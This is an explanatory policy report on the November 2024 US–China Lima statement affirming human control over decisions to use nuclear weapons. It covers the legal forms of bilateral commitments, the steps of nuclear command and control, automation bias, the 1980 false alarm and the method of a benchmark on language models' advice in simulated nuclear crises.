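# Narrow bilateral AI commitments: the 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons and what followed

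## How states make promises, and where AI meets nuclear command

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their one-sentence Lima statement covers only that decision and only their two countries. By then, diplomats at the United Nations had spent a decade discussing weapons that pick their own targets but had not produced a treaty. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, reached further understandings with Xi about AI in September 2026, also without a treaty. The Lima statement and the 2026 understandings are narrow bilateral commitments, in which two governments, in this case rivals, promise each other something specific in a few lines.

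The value of such a promise depends partly on the form governments give it and on what it covers. The Lima statement covers the system for deciding on and ordering nuclear use.

### From treaty to readout

US practice offers a fairly clear set of distinctions, and it shapes the American half of any US–China understanding. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, sets out the binding forms. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, sorted the non-binding ones after collecting more than three thousand of them. From the most formal to the least:

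- A treaty, in the American sense, is a binding agreement that two-thirds of the Senate must approve before the president ratifies it. (International lawyers use the word more widely, for any binding agreement between states.)
- An executive agreement is just as binding abroad, but the president concludes it without the Senate's consent, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or the powers of the office.
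- A formal non-binding agreement looks like a treaty, often with numbered articles and a starting date, but the governments do not intend it to create legal obligations.
- A joint statement is a single text that governments issue after a meeting to record what they agreed or plan to do. It tends to read like a press release.
- Parallel readouts have no common text. Each government publishes its own summary of the meeting, and outsiders have to compare the two.

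A political commitment is a promise that should guide a state's conduct without creating a legal duty. States can make one through a formal non-binding agreement, a joint statement or a readout. The 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, in which the United States and China set out principles for their relations, was a joint statement. The United States considered the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a formal non-binding agreement, though Iran insisted that it was binding. Also in 2015, Barack Obama and Xi reached an understanding on cybersecurity, which the White House announced in a "fact sheet" and Beijing in a readout. Neither government had published the underlying agreement when Bradley and colleagues wrote about it in 2023.

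Readouts leave more room for doubt than the other forms. For the Trump–Xi meeting of September 2026, for example, outsiders have no shared text to consult for exactly what the two leaders promised. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, quoted both sides' versions. US officials announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. Chinese officials wrote that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and that AI must stay under human control.

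A state that breaks a treaty is responsible for the breach under international law, and the other side may claim reparations or take countermeasures. Breaking a political commitment has no such legal consequences. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026) presented the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, with a draft definition of a non-binding agreement as a written agreement that does not, as such, create rights or obligations under international law. Whether a text fits the definition depends mainly on what the governments intended, which drafters signal through their choice of words. NOAA's *Guidance on Legal Determinations Under the Case-Zablocki Act*, a manual for staff at the US ocean and weather agency, lists these signals in a table. Governments that call themselves "parties" and say they "shall" do something probably mean to be legally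 bound, while those that call themselves "participants" and say they "intend to" do it probably do not. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Hathaway that State Department lawyers review such texts by email and sometimes reply only to ask that "shall" be changed to "intend to".

In a 2025 submission, the United States asked the Commission to stop using the word "agreement" for non-binding texts, but the Commission's drafting committee kept the word.

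Presidents have practical reasons for preferring the looser forms. According to Bradley and colleagues, Bill Clinton sent the Senate about twenty-three treaties a year and Obama about five. When a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he answered that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". A non-binding text needs no vote and can deal with practically any subject. A later president can also drop it with few consequences. That is a weakness, but it may be part of the appeal for two governments that distrust each other.

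Congress also sees less of these texts. Since September 2023 the Secretary of State has had to send it the more important non-binding instruments, but the rule exempts those that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) cites scholars who suspect that the exemption covers a considerable number. Whether an understanding about nuclear command is exempt depends on the authority the administration relied on. With two separate readouts, it is also unclear which text the Secretary would submit.

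### Limits, checks and confidence

A state can promise a great deal or almost nothing in any of these forms. An arms limit is a demanding promise because it caps or bans something a state could otherwise build or use. New START, for example, limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026 without a successor.

States that accept such limits usually want verification, a way for one party to check whether another keeps a commitment. Verification is harder for software than for missile silos, which analysts can count in satellite photographs. Such photographs can't show what role software plays in a command post, and a government that let foreign inspectors in to check would reveal much more than that role.

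Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notice of exercises and exchanges of data about forces, help governments understand each other's conduct without restricting their weapons. They make each side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. War on the Rocks places the September 2026 dialogue and incident channel in this category because they restrain neither country's AI and come with no verification or enforcement. The same article acknowledges the drawbacks of such measures, citing Russia, which in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement for exchanging military data. Even so, when a state departs from an expected routine, the change may give its rivals early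 warning.

The Lima statement fits neither category well. It looks like a limit because it concerns how a state may decide to use its weapons, but it reduces no arsenal and nobody can verify it. It also doesn't open a communication channel or require notifications, as a confidence-building measure normally would.

It is also, at least on the American side, a restating pledge, a commitment to do what a state says is already its policy. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear weapons policy, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. That commitment came two years before Lima and went further, because it covered the information that reaches the president as well as the decision itself. Scholars of international agreements use "depth"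 to mean how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done without it. A restating pledge has about zero depth when it is made, but it could still matter later if the policy would otherwise have changed.

### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the orders. The American system is much better documented than the Chinese one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a Congressional Budget Office projection that maintaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

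The work runs roughly in this order. Infrared satellites detect a missile launch, and ground radars track the missiles as they approach. A warning system then combines the data so that officers can judge whether an attack on North America, or on US assets or allies, is under way. They use two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one sensor is less likely to be mistaken for an attack. The president confers with advisers and commanders. If he orders nuclear use, the order has to reach bombers in the air, submarines under water and missile crews across the Midwest. All of this must work during and after a nuclear attack, so the Air Force keeps modified Boeing 747s as flying command posts, and the Navy flies converted 707s that relay orders to submarines.

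A nuclear command system has to meet two competing requirements. Forces must be able to carry out an authorised order even under the worst conditions, and they must never act on an accidental or unauthorised one.

AI appeals to the people who run this system mainly because they have too much data and too little time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and every minute staff spend sorting sensor readings leaves the president less time to think. General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, argued at a military intelligence conference in 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, he pointed to an overwhelming flow of sensor data but insisted that AI must never make the decisions.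 He was describing decision support, which is software that gathers or ranks information or recommends actions for a human who formally decides.

Air Force and Space Force officials list more uses in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, including getting orders through quickly and securely, processing intelligence, and managing maintenance and logistics. They promise that humans will stay in the loop "or at least on" it. This promise is looser than it sounds because, in the usual meaning of the terms, a machine with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before acting, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person steps in.

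Sources disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command and control. Breaking Defense (2025) described it as the one area that had stayed off-limits while the US military tried AI on nearly everything else. But automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that early-warning sensors use simpler forms of AI. Much of this disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. Any definition would include a large language model that summarises a crisis for the president, but only a broad one would include a program that picks out a missile's heat from the background.

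Almost nobody in the US or Chinese government defends letting a computer decide by itself to launch nuclear weapons. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow. The harder cases arise earlier, when software shapes what a human sees before deciding whether to launch.

### Autonomous weapons and frontier AI

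Two other terms need separating from all this, because diplomats and journalists often discuss them in the same breath.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that soldiers release over an area to find and strike tanks by itself fits this definition. A nuclear missile that flies unaided to its target does not, because a human planner chose the coordinates, even if no one can do much about the missile after launch. Autonomous weapons mostly concern conventional war, and governments have debated them at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members proceed by consensus.

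Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. Private companies build these models, and the same model can write software, summarise intelligence or help to plan an attack, so a promise about them would affect much more than the armed forces. War on the Rocks argues that great powers will hesitate to accept any constraint on the technology because it has so many uses, its military value is uncertain and cheating is hard to detect. Researchers at Perry World House are more hopeful about military uses. They argue that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years, and that commercial standards and testing practices are easier to write into an agreement than secret programmes because they are already partly public.

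The contrast between the one-sentence Lima statement and a decade of UN talks suggests that two rivals can agree on a narrow point more easily than a large group of states can agree on a body of rules. But Washington and Beijing may simply have chosen a point on which neither had to give anything up. It is also unclear how binding the statement is, since a breach has no legal consequences and neither government can inspect the other's command posts. These questions matter more now that US and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI in general. The Lima statement covers one decision that very few people could ever make, within systems that governments own and run. It is far from clear whether the same kind of promise can be a model for frontier AI, which companies develop, sell and keep replacing.

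## The Lima statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi's sentence on nuclear weapons came a year and a day after they made a much vaguer promise about AI at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they agreed that their governments should hold talks about the dangers of advanced AI and about making it safer. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave reporters a less detailed account, published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023). He listed the agreement to hold AI talks under global governance, after climate change, and did not mention risk or safety. Neither account connected AI with nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the Chinese version vaguer and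 noted that the two governments had not made clear the form or substance of the talks.

### A year of talks

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included Commerce Department officials. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists both delegations and mentions no defence ministry on either side. The Chinese list may be incomplete, but it doesn't look like either government set up the meeting to negotiate about nuclear command.

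Both sides called the Geneva discussion constructive, but each also made its complaints public. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), a report by China's state broadcaster CGTN, says Chinese officials objected to US "restrictions and repression" in the field. They also argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement, an outcome that *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), published by China-US Focus, described as unsurprising. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later conceded in an essay in the Indian newspaper Mint that Geneva had produced no significant results, although he thought it useful that the two sides had identified areas of risk that needed more work.

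The two governments cooperated better at the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which Axios' *Scoop* (2024) treated as a rare diplomatic victory for Washington. In July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to build and use AI. The United States was not among the twenty-eight sponsors of China's draft in late June (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI*, 2024). The resolution had more than 140 sponsors by the time the Assembly adopted it on 1 July (Lederer, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, 2024). Each government later described itself as a co-sponsor of the other's resolution.

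The link between these resolutions and the Lima statement is easy to overstate. The American resolution applied only outside the military and created no rules, according to the legal journal note *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024). The Chinese draft excluded the development and use of AI "for military purposes". Diplomats probably gained some practice in agreeing on words about AI while their governments fought over it elsewhere. On the day the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role and, in the same remarks, attacked a US Treasury plan to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips.

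The public record of the nuclear sentence starts with an American request in early May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States had firmly committed itself to leaving any decision on nuclear use to a human being. He said Britain and France had done the same and that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reported that Dean wanted this to become a norm among the P5, the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

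A week after the Geneva talks, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, suggested that the next round of US–China talks take up the same subject because China's nuclear arsenal was growing. In RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), he cited an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021, compared with 3,708 American warheads.

CSIS's *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, a translated Chinese essay on what the AI dialogue could cover, described some agreement on basic principles for military AI but suggested that crime, terrorism and the social effects of AI would make for more fruitful discussion. In Lima, however, the most specific thing the two presidents affirmed about AI concerned nuclear weapons.

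Sullivan wrote in Mint that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. If so, officials had started by the time of the Woodside meeting, months before Dean made his request in public. The two governments have not published drafts, so outsiders can't tell what they argued about. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) mentions months of reported resistance. At Sullivan's press briefing in Lima, a reporter pointed out that only weeks earlier China had refused to join a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing had changed its mind and why. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan replied that he could not speak to China's decision-making. When asked again whether the Chinese position had moved, he said that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and left reporters "to fill in the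 gaps".

### One White House text and two Chinese ones

No joint or signed text has come to light. The record consists of parallel readouts, and there are more than most accounts suggest because the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two. The ministry's website dates the first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), to 08:28 on 17 November. The second, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), came from the ministry's spokesperson and is timed at 12:04 the same day. The White House (2024) gave its version of the statement in three consecutive sentences of a long readout. The table sets the three texts side by side.

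| Point | White House | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 08:28 | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI so far | "candid and constructive" | "candid and constructive" | "candid and constructive" |
| UN resolutions | Each side co-sponsored the other's | Same | Same |
| Risk and safety | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Nothing | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
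| Cooperation and "AI for good" | Included | Included | Included |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | Leaders "stressed the need to maintain human control" | Leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" |
| Military AI | Consider the risks and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Consider the risks and adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" |

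The first Chinese text includes the White House's nuclear sentence but none of its language on the dangers of AI. The second includes most of what was missing, in wording so close to the American text that officials had almost certainly agreed on it beforehand. The differences in wording, such as "make AI safer" for "improve AI safety", look like translation. The White House gave military AI its own sentence, while the Chinese spokesperson joined it to the nuclear point with "and".

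Still, the two Chinese texts did not have the same standing. The earlier one was the official readout of what the presidents had said, and the later one was a spokesperson's background on it. Xinhua, the state news agency, followed the shorter version. The Chinese-language report by its journalists Han and Yang does not mention AI risk or prudence in military AI. Beijing therefore acknowledged both points in public but gave them less prominence than the nuclear one, for reasons that can only be guessed at.

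The Chinese grammar also differs a little from the official English. Han and Yang put the whole AI passage in one long sentence about what the two heads of state held to be true. The sentence covers the AI dialogue, the UN resolutions and international cooperation. Its final clause, which opens with the word for "should" (*ying*), says that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The ministry's translators separated this clause and gave it its own verb, "stressed", so a reader of the English might think that the presidents made this point separately rather than as the last item in a list.

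Another oddity in all three texts is that the nuclear sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". It is a statement about AI only because it appears in a paragraph about AI. Xinhua's editors evidently thought readers needed help with this, because in the agency's short English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), the leaders stress the need for "human control, instead of AI" over the decision. Read literally, the official version would also exclude an automatic launch by a device with no AI. Nobody defined human control, so the phrase could cover much more or much less than it seems to.

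Sullivan told reporters that the White House would present the sentence "as an agreement in our readout". The readout does not call it an agreement. It says the leaders "affirmed" a need, just as they affirmed the need to maintain military-to-military communication. In his later essay, Sullivan called it a "joint statement", which is accurate about the content, though each government issued its own statement.

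### Who had already promised it

The sentence contained nothing new for the United States, because the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) had already made the broader "in the loop" commitment. Britain, France and the United States had also made it jointly in July 2022, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in the actions that inform and execute a decision to use nuclear weapons.

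Unlike these earlier promises, the Lima sentence does not cover the steps before and after the decision, such as assessing a warning before it reaches the president or passing on an order. Dean's public request in May had already used the narrower formula, that a human being should make the decision, so the Lima wording is weak evidence that American negotiators started with the wider one and gave ground. Dean may have been simplifying for reporters, or officials may have settled by then on the least that Beijing might accept. In either case, China agreed to roughly what he had publicly asked of it. Russia did not take part, so Lima fell short of the norm among five powers that he had hoped for.

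MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before, at least publicly, and Dean's appeal six months earlier would have made no sense if it had. China had spoken about military AI in more general terms that did not commit it to anything about its own nuclear forces. Lederer reported that in July Fu called for international measures to reduce the dangers of AI, noted that China was taking part in the Geneva negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, and broadly supported the idea of a General Assembly resolution on military AI.

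Nothing in either Chinese text suggests that China had planned to let a computer decide on nuclear use, or that it cancelled any programme because of Lima. The statement may well have described existing Chinese practice. In that case, the pledge restated what was already policy in both countries, but only Washington had published its policy before. Other governments gained a sentence from Xi that they could quote back to China if its policy ever appeared to change.

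### Sullivan's case for it, and the case against

Asked in Lima how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he didn't believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI "not being able to reach a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in those fields. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and a straightforward proposition was a good place to start. He classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which he said deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He said he wasn't predicting further steps.

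This modest defence leaves him open to the obvious complaint that the sentence required nothing of either side. Neither government named a weapon, programme or budget that it would change. The day's coverage was similarly divided. GZERO Media called the sentence a big victory for Biden. *Reading between the lines*, a comparison of the two readouts by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, presents the American text as largely a repeat of Woodside's, with the nuclear sentence as its one notable development. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, reporting for Reuters, could not tell whether the sentence would lead to anything further.

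Sullivan responded to the complaint in Mint about a year later. He granted that the statement might sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", since hardly any reasonable person wants AI in control of nuclear weapons, but said that no agreement with the Chinese government is easy. He argued that Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it with the United States would put some distance between China and Russia.

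This argument rests partly on the inference that a sentence that took more than a year to negotiate can't have been trivial. A long negotiation is good evidence of reluctance, but Chinese officials could have had many reasons for reluctance other than wanting to automate a nuclear launch. They may have suspected a trap in the wording, held back an easy concession until the presidents met, or used it in bargaining over other issues. The two countries had many such issues in 2024, including US export controls, which took up a good part of Xi's opening remarks in Lima.

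Sullivan's point about Russia matters because it suggests that China may have conceded something. If Moscow had been resisting such language and Beijing had gone along with it, Xi's agreement slightly strained their partnership. Sullivan was in a position to know, but he was also the official with the most reason to make the result look hard-won. The available evidence is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it. The Chinese texts contain no criticism of Russia and no sign that China sees the sentence as a departure from a shared position. In the same readout, the ministry described China's conduct on Ukraine as "fair and square", on a day when Biden had complained about Chinese support for Russia's defence industry. When reporters in Lima invited Sullivan to say that China had changed its position, he declined.

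China may also have had a simpler reason for refusing a text in Seoul and accepting a similar one in Lima a few weeks later. A bilateral meeting gave Xi recognition as the leader of one of two powers that settle such matters between themselves, which a conference with dozens of states couldn't. This explanation is in tension with what Chinese officials had said in Geneva about the UN as the main channel, but it matches Xi's description of the relationship with Washington at the start of the meeting as "the world's most important bilateral relationship". He may have cared about this recognition as much as about Moscow, or more.

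The complaint that the statement conceded nothing applies most strongly to the United States, which repeated part of a policy it had published two years earlier and received in exchange a Chinese statement it can't verify. Because the United States gave up so little, even a slight benefit would make the exchange worthwhile. A harder objection to answer is that an easy commitment can take the place of a difficult one, letting both governments report progress on military AI without addressing the warning and advisory systems where AI is more likely to matter. Harjani had raised a similar worry in May, noting that a run of summits and declarations on AI had brought nobody meaningfully closer to binding rules for its military use.

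### After Lima

Biden had two months left in office when a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement or anything else from the meeting. Sullivan said, "No, obviously not." The incoming administration would make its own decisions. The presidents had only affirmed the need for human control, so Trump could ignore the statement without having to withdraw from a treaty.

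The two governments also announced no second round of the Geneva talks, no working group on nuclear risk and no date by which officials should report back. The White House readout ended by calling for continued use of "diplomatic, military, law enforcement, commercial, and financial channels", without listing the AI dialogue. In the Chinese readout, the presidents likewise spoke well of the channels for military, economic and financial matters, while AI appeared only as a field in which they had made progress. Harjani had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the bilateral AI talks.

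In his essay, written about a year after Lima, Sullivan was still urging the two governments to begin sustained, senior-level diplomacy on AI risks. By then China had announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which are critical for making microchips. The official steps he cited were the Geneva session and the Lima sentence, both from 2024. If either government had since reaffirmed the sentence or written it into a new nuclear policy, he would have had good reason to mention it, because it would have been the best available evidence for his case. He thought "Track 2" meetings, in which academics and business people from both countries talk without their governments, were valuable but no substitute for official contact.

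His silence is indirect evidence and doesn't show that either country abandoned the commitment. A government that already follows a policy has little reason to announce it again. When Trump and Xi discussed AI in September 2026, Chinese officials wrote that AI must remain under human control, which is far broader than the wording on nuclear weapons that Xi had accepted in Lima.

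## What human control over nuclear use leaves open

The Lima sentence applies to "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which comes fairly late in a nuclear crisis. The table lists the steps in order, from the first sign of a missile to a launch, and shows whether a plain reading of the sentence rules out giving each one to AI.

| Step | What AI could do | Does the Lima wording forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
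| Sensing | Pick out a missile's heat or radar track from the background | No |
| Warning | Combine data from several sensors and raise the alarm | No |
| Assessment | Estimate whether the attack is real, who launched it and where it is heading | No |
| Options | Rank targets, draft strike plans and recommend one | No |
| Authorisation | Decide to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Transmission | Route the order around damaged communication links | No, if a human has made the decision |
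| Release | Launch and steer weapons, perhaps choosing among targets | Unclear |

The 2024 statement would still allow a computer to detect incoming missiles, identify them as an attack and recommend a single response, as long as a person then decided whether to use nuclear weapons.

American officials never meant to keep AI out of the other steps. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview with two former officials, Chris McGuire called "no AI" in nuclear command a "profoundly wrong" summary of the policy, which he worked on at the White House. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and wants to keep it only from the decision to use the weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy on Biden's National Security Council, said that at the options step during a nuclear war, AI might advise the president that a target matters little to his aims or that other weapons have already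 destroyed it.

The Lima sentence is unclear even about authorisation. It could require a human decision for every nuclear use or only for the first. McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he thinks AI might make many later decisions after missiles have been launched, potentially including further nuclear use. The sentence also doesn't specify when the human must decide. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to send retaliation orders if an attack had killed the leadership. A leader who switched on a fully automatic version before a war could claim to have already made the decision.

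Vaddi raised a similar problem about release. He imagined a president approving a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous systems already in the region then finding the targets. He said no American nuclear delivery system works this way, and he was thinking about thirty years ahead. Whether this would count as human control depends on whether "use" refers to the whole plan or to each weapon.

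### When a decision becomes assent

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or they may miss a problem because the computer didn't flag it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to flag a problem, students using it were more likely to miss the problem than students with no aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong prompts, even though the gauges contradicted it.

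Lack of time probably makes this worse, because checking a computer's work is slow. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, spoke of presidents with five minutes to choose a war plan. A president can't re-examine the radar data in that time, so he has to accept the account he receives or reject it on instinct. If he rejects a true warning, he may lose much of his nuclear force and perhaps his life. He would still formally make the decision, which would satisfy the Lima wording, but he might contribute little beyond his consent.

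AI could also save some of this time. Vaddi argued that it might give a president better information for deciding, for instance, whether to strike back at once or ride out the attack. The effect depends on how governments use the time they save, since commanders could use it to think or to plan for a faster launch. A country confident that enough of its weapons would survive can wait, regardless of any computer recommendation.

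### The false alarm of 3 June 1980

Early on 3 June 1980, screens at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Seconds later they showed more. Duty officers called NORAD, the US–Canadian command in Colorado that monitored the warning sensors, and learned that the sensors had detected nothing. The screens in Nebraska cleared, then showed an attack by land-based missiles, and screens at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched ones. Bomber crews started their engines, and a flying command post took off in the Pacific before officers called off the alert.

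Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false warning for the Senate Armed Services Committee. The cause was a faulty computer chip in the equipment that passed NORAD's warnings to other headquarters. To check the link, this equipment constantly sent test messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Engineers found the faulty chip after the false warning came back three days later.

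No AI was involved, and every sensor worked. Officers caught the error because they could telephone people who were looking at the original data, and because the screens showed conflicting information that made no military sense. Software that merged the displays into one clear summary might have hidden those conflicts. Vaddi thinks American safety practices have made false alarms much less likely since the Cold War, though not impossible.

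### How much an alarm is worth

Even an extremely accurate warning system can produce alarms that are nearly always false. The following numbers are invented to show why. Suppose that a system examines 10,000 harmless events a year, such as satellite launches and odd reflections of sunlight, and mistakes 0.01% of them for an attack. It will raise one false alarm a year on average. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 10,000, and that the system would never miss one. Over 10,000 years there would be about 10,000 false alarms and one real one. The probability that a given alarm is real is

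0.0001 ÷ (1 + 0.0001), or about one in 10,000.

To judge the alarm properly, an officer needs to know how many false alarms to expect and how likely an attack was before this one sounded. If he knows only that the system correctly classifies 99.99% of harmless events, he could easily conclude that the missiles are almost certainly on their way. In a crisis that raised the yearly chance of attack to one in 100, the same alarm would be real about one time in 101. That is still a small probability, but it is a hundred times larger than before, solely because the political situation changed.

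He also needs to know whether a second warning is independent of the first. Suppose a separate radar would confirm every real attack and, by coincidence, one false alarm in 1,000. If it confirms this warning, the probability of a real attack rises from about one in 10,000 to about one in 11. If the second warning only repeats the first system's data, the probability doesn't change. In 1980 the screens in Nebraska and at the Pentagon both received their data through the same faulty equipment.

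AI makes both of these harder to know. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test a warning program partly on simulations, and its error rate in a real crisis is partly a guess. Two programs trained on similar data may also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The opposite danger is that, after a long run of false alarms, officers may dismiss a real one.

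### What is known about American and Chinese systems

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far either country has brought AI into these steps. Saalman (2026) surveyed official documents, technical journals, and press and industry reports in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

General Cotton of Strategic Command told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He saw opportunities to bring AI into nuclear systems, and he repeated the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop. His testimony is evidence that the broader American policy survived into Trump's second term, at least for a while. The administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, and Saalman found no explicit reversal of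 the earlier wording.

Most of the American uses she lists have little to do with launch decisions. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. Drones inspect the surfaces of B-52 bombers for maintenance crews. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists command terminals and presidential voice conferencing as places where AI could be used, but that doesn't show that anyone has deployed it there.

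The evidence on China is thinner. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight. By 2015, a state-owned missile maker had begun work on software to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. Both projects would help with sensing and warning. For missiles and bombers, Saalman relies mostly on inference. She writes that AI "would" improve the DF-26 missile's ability to hit moving ships and that the H-20 bomber "may" have some AI. Her executive summary presents such functions as already integrated, but these entries don't establish that.

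China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, which complicates any promise that covers only nuclear weapons. American policy calls for human control over nuclear use but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over conventional force. Saalman warns that this distinction is hard to maintain for weapons that can carry either type of warhead.

China's wording has also shifted. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government called for human control over "all relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman sees this as a return to an older, vaguer formula and a sign that the Chinese position could change. The phrase can also be read more generously, since nuclear weapons are surely relevant and nothing she quotes withdraws the Lima sentence. Neither text specifies which steps a human must control, and China reveals too little about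 its command system for outsiders to work it out. SIPRI notes that states have no shared understanding of terms such as "human control" and "human-in-the-loop". A Chinese scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* has urged Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition.

### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models could help with assessment and options because they can summarise reports and compare courses of action. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. About half the scenarios were crises in which the model had to recommend one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear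 force. The researchers varied the country the model advised and sometimes added sentences about the danger to that country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. They put each prompt to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

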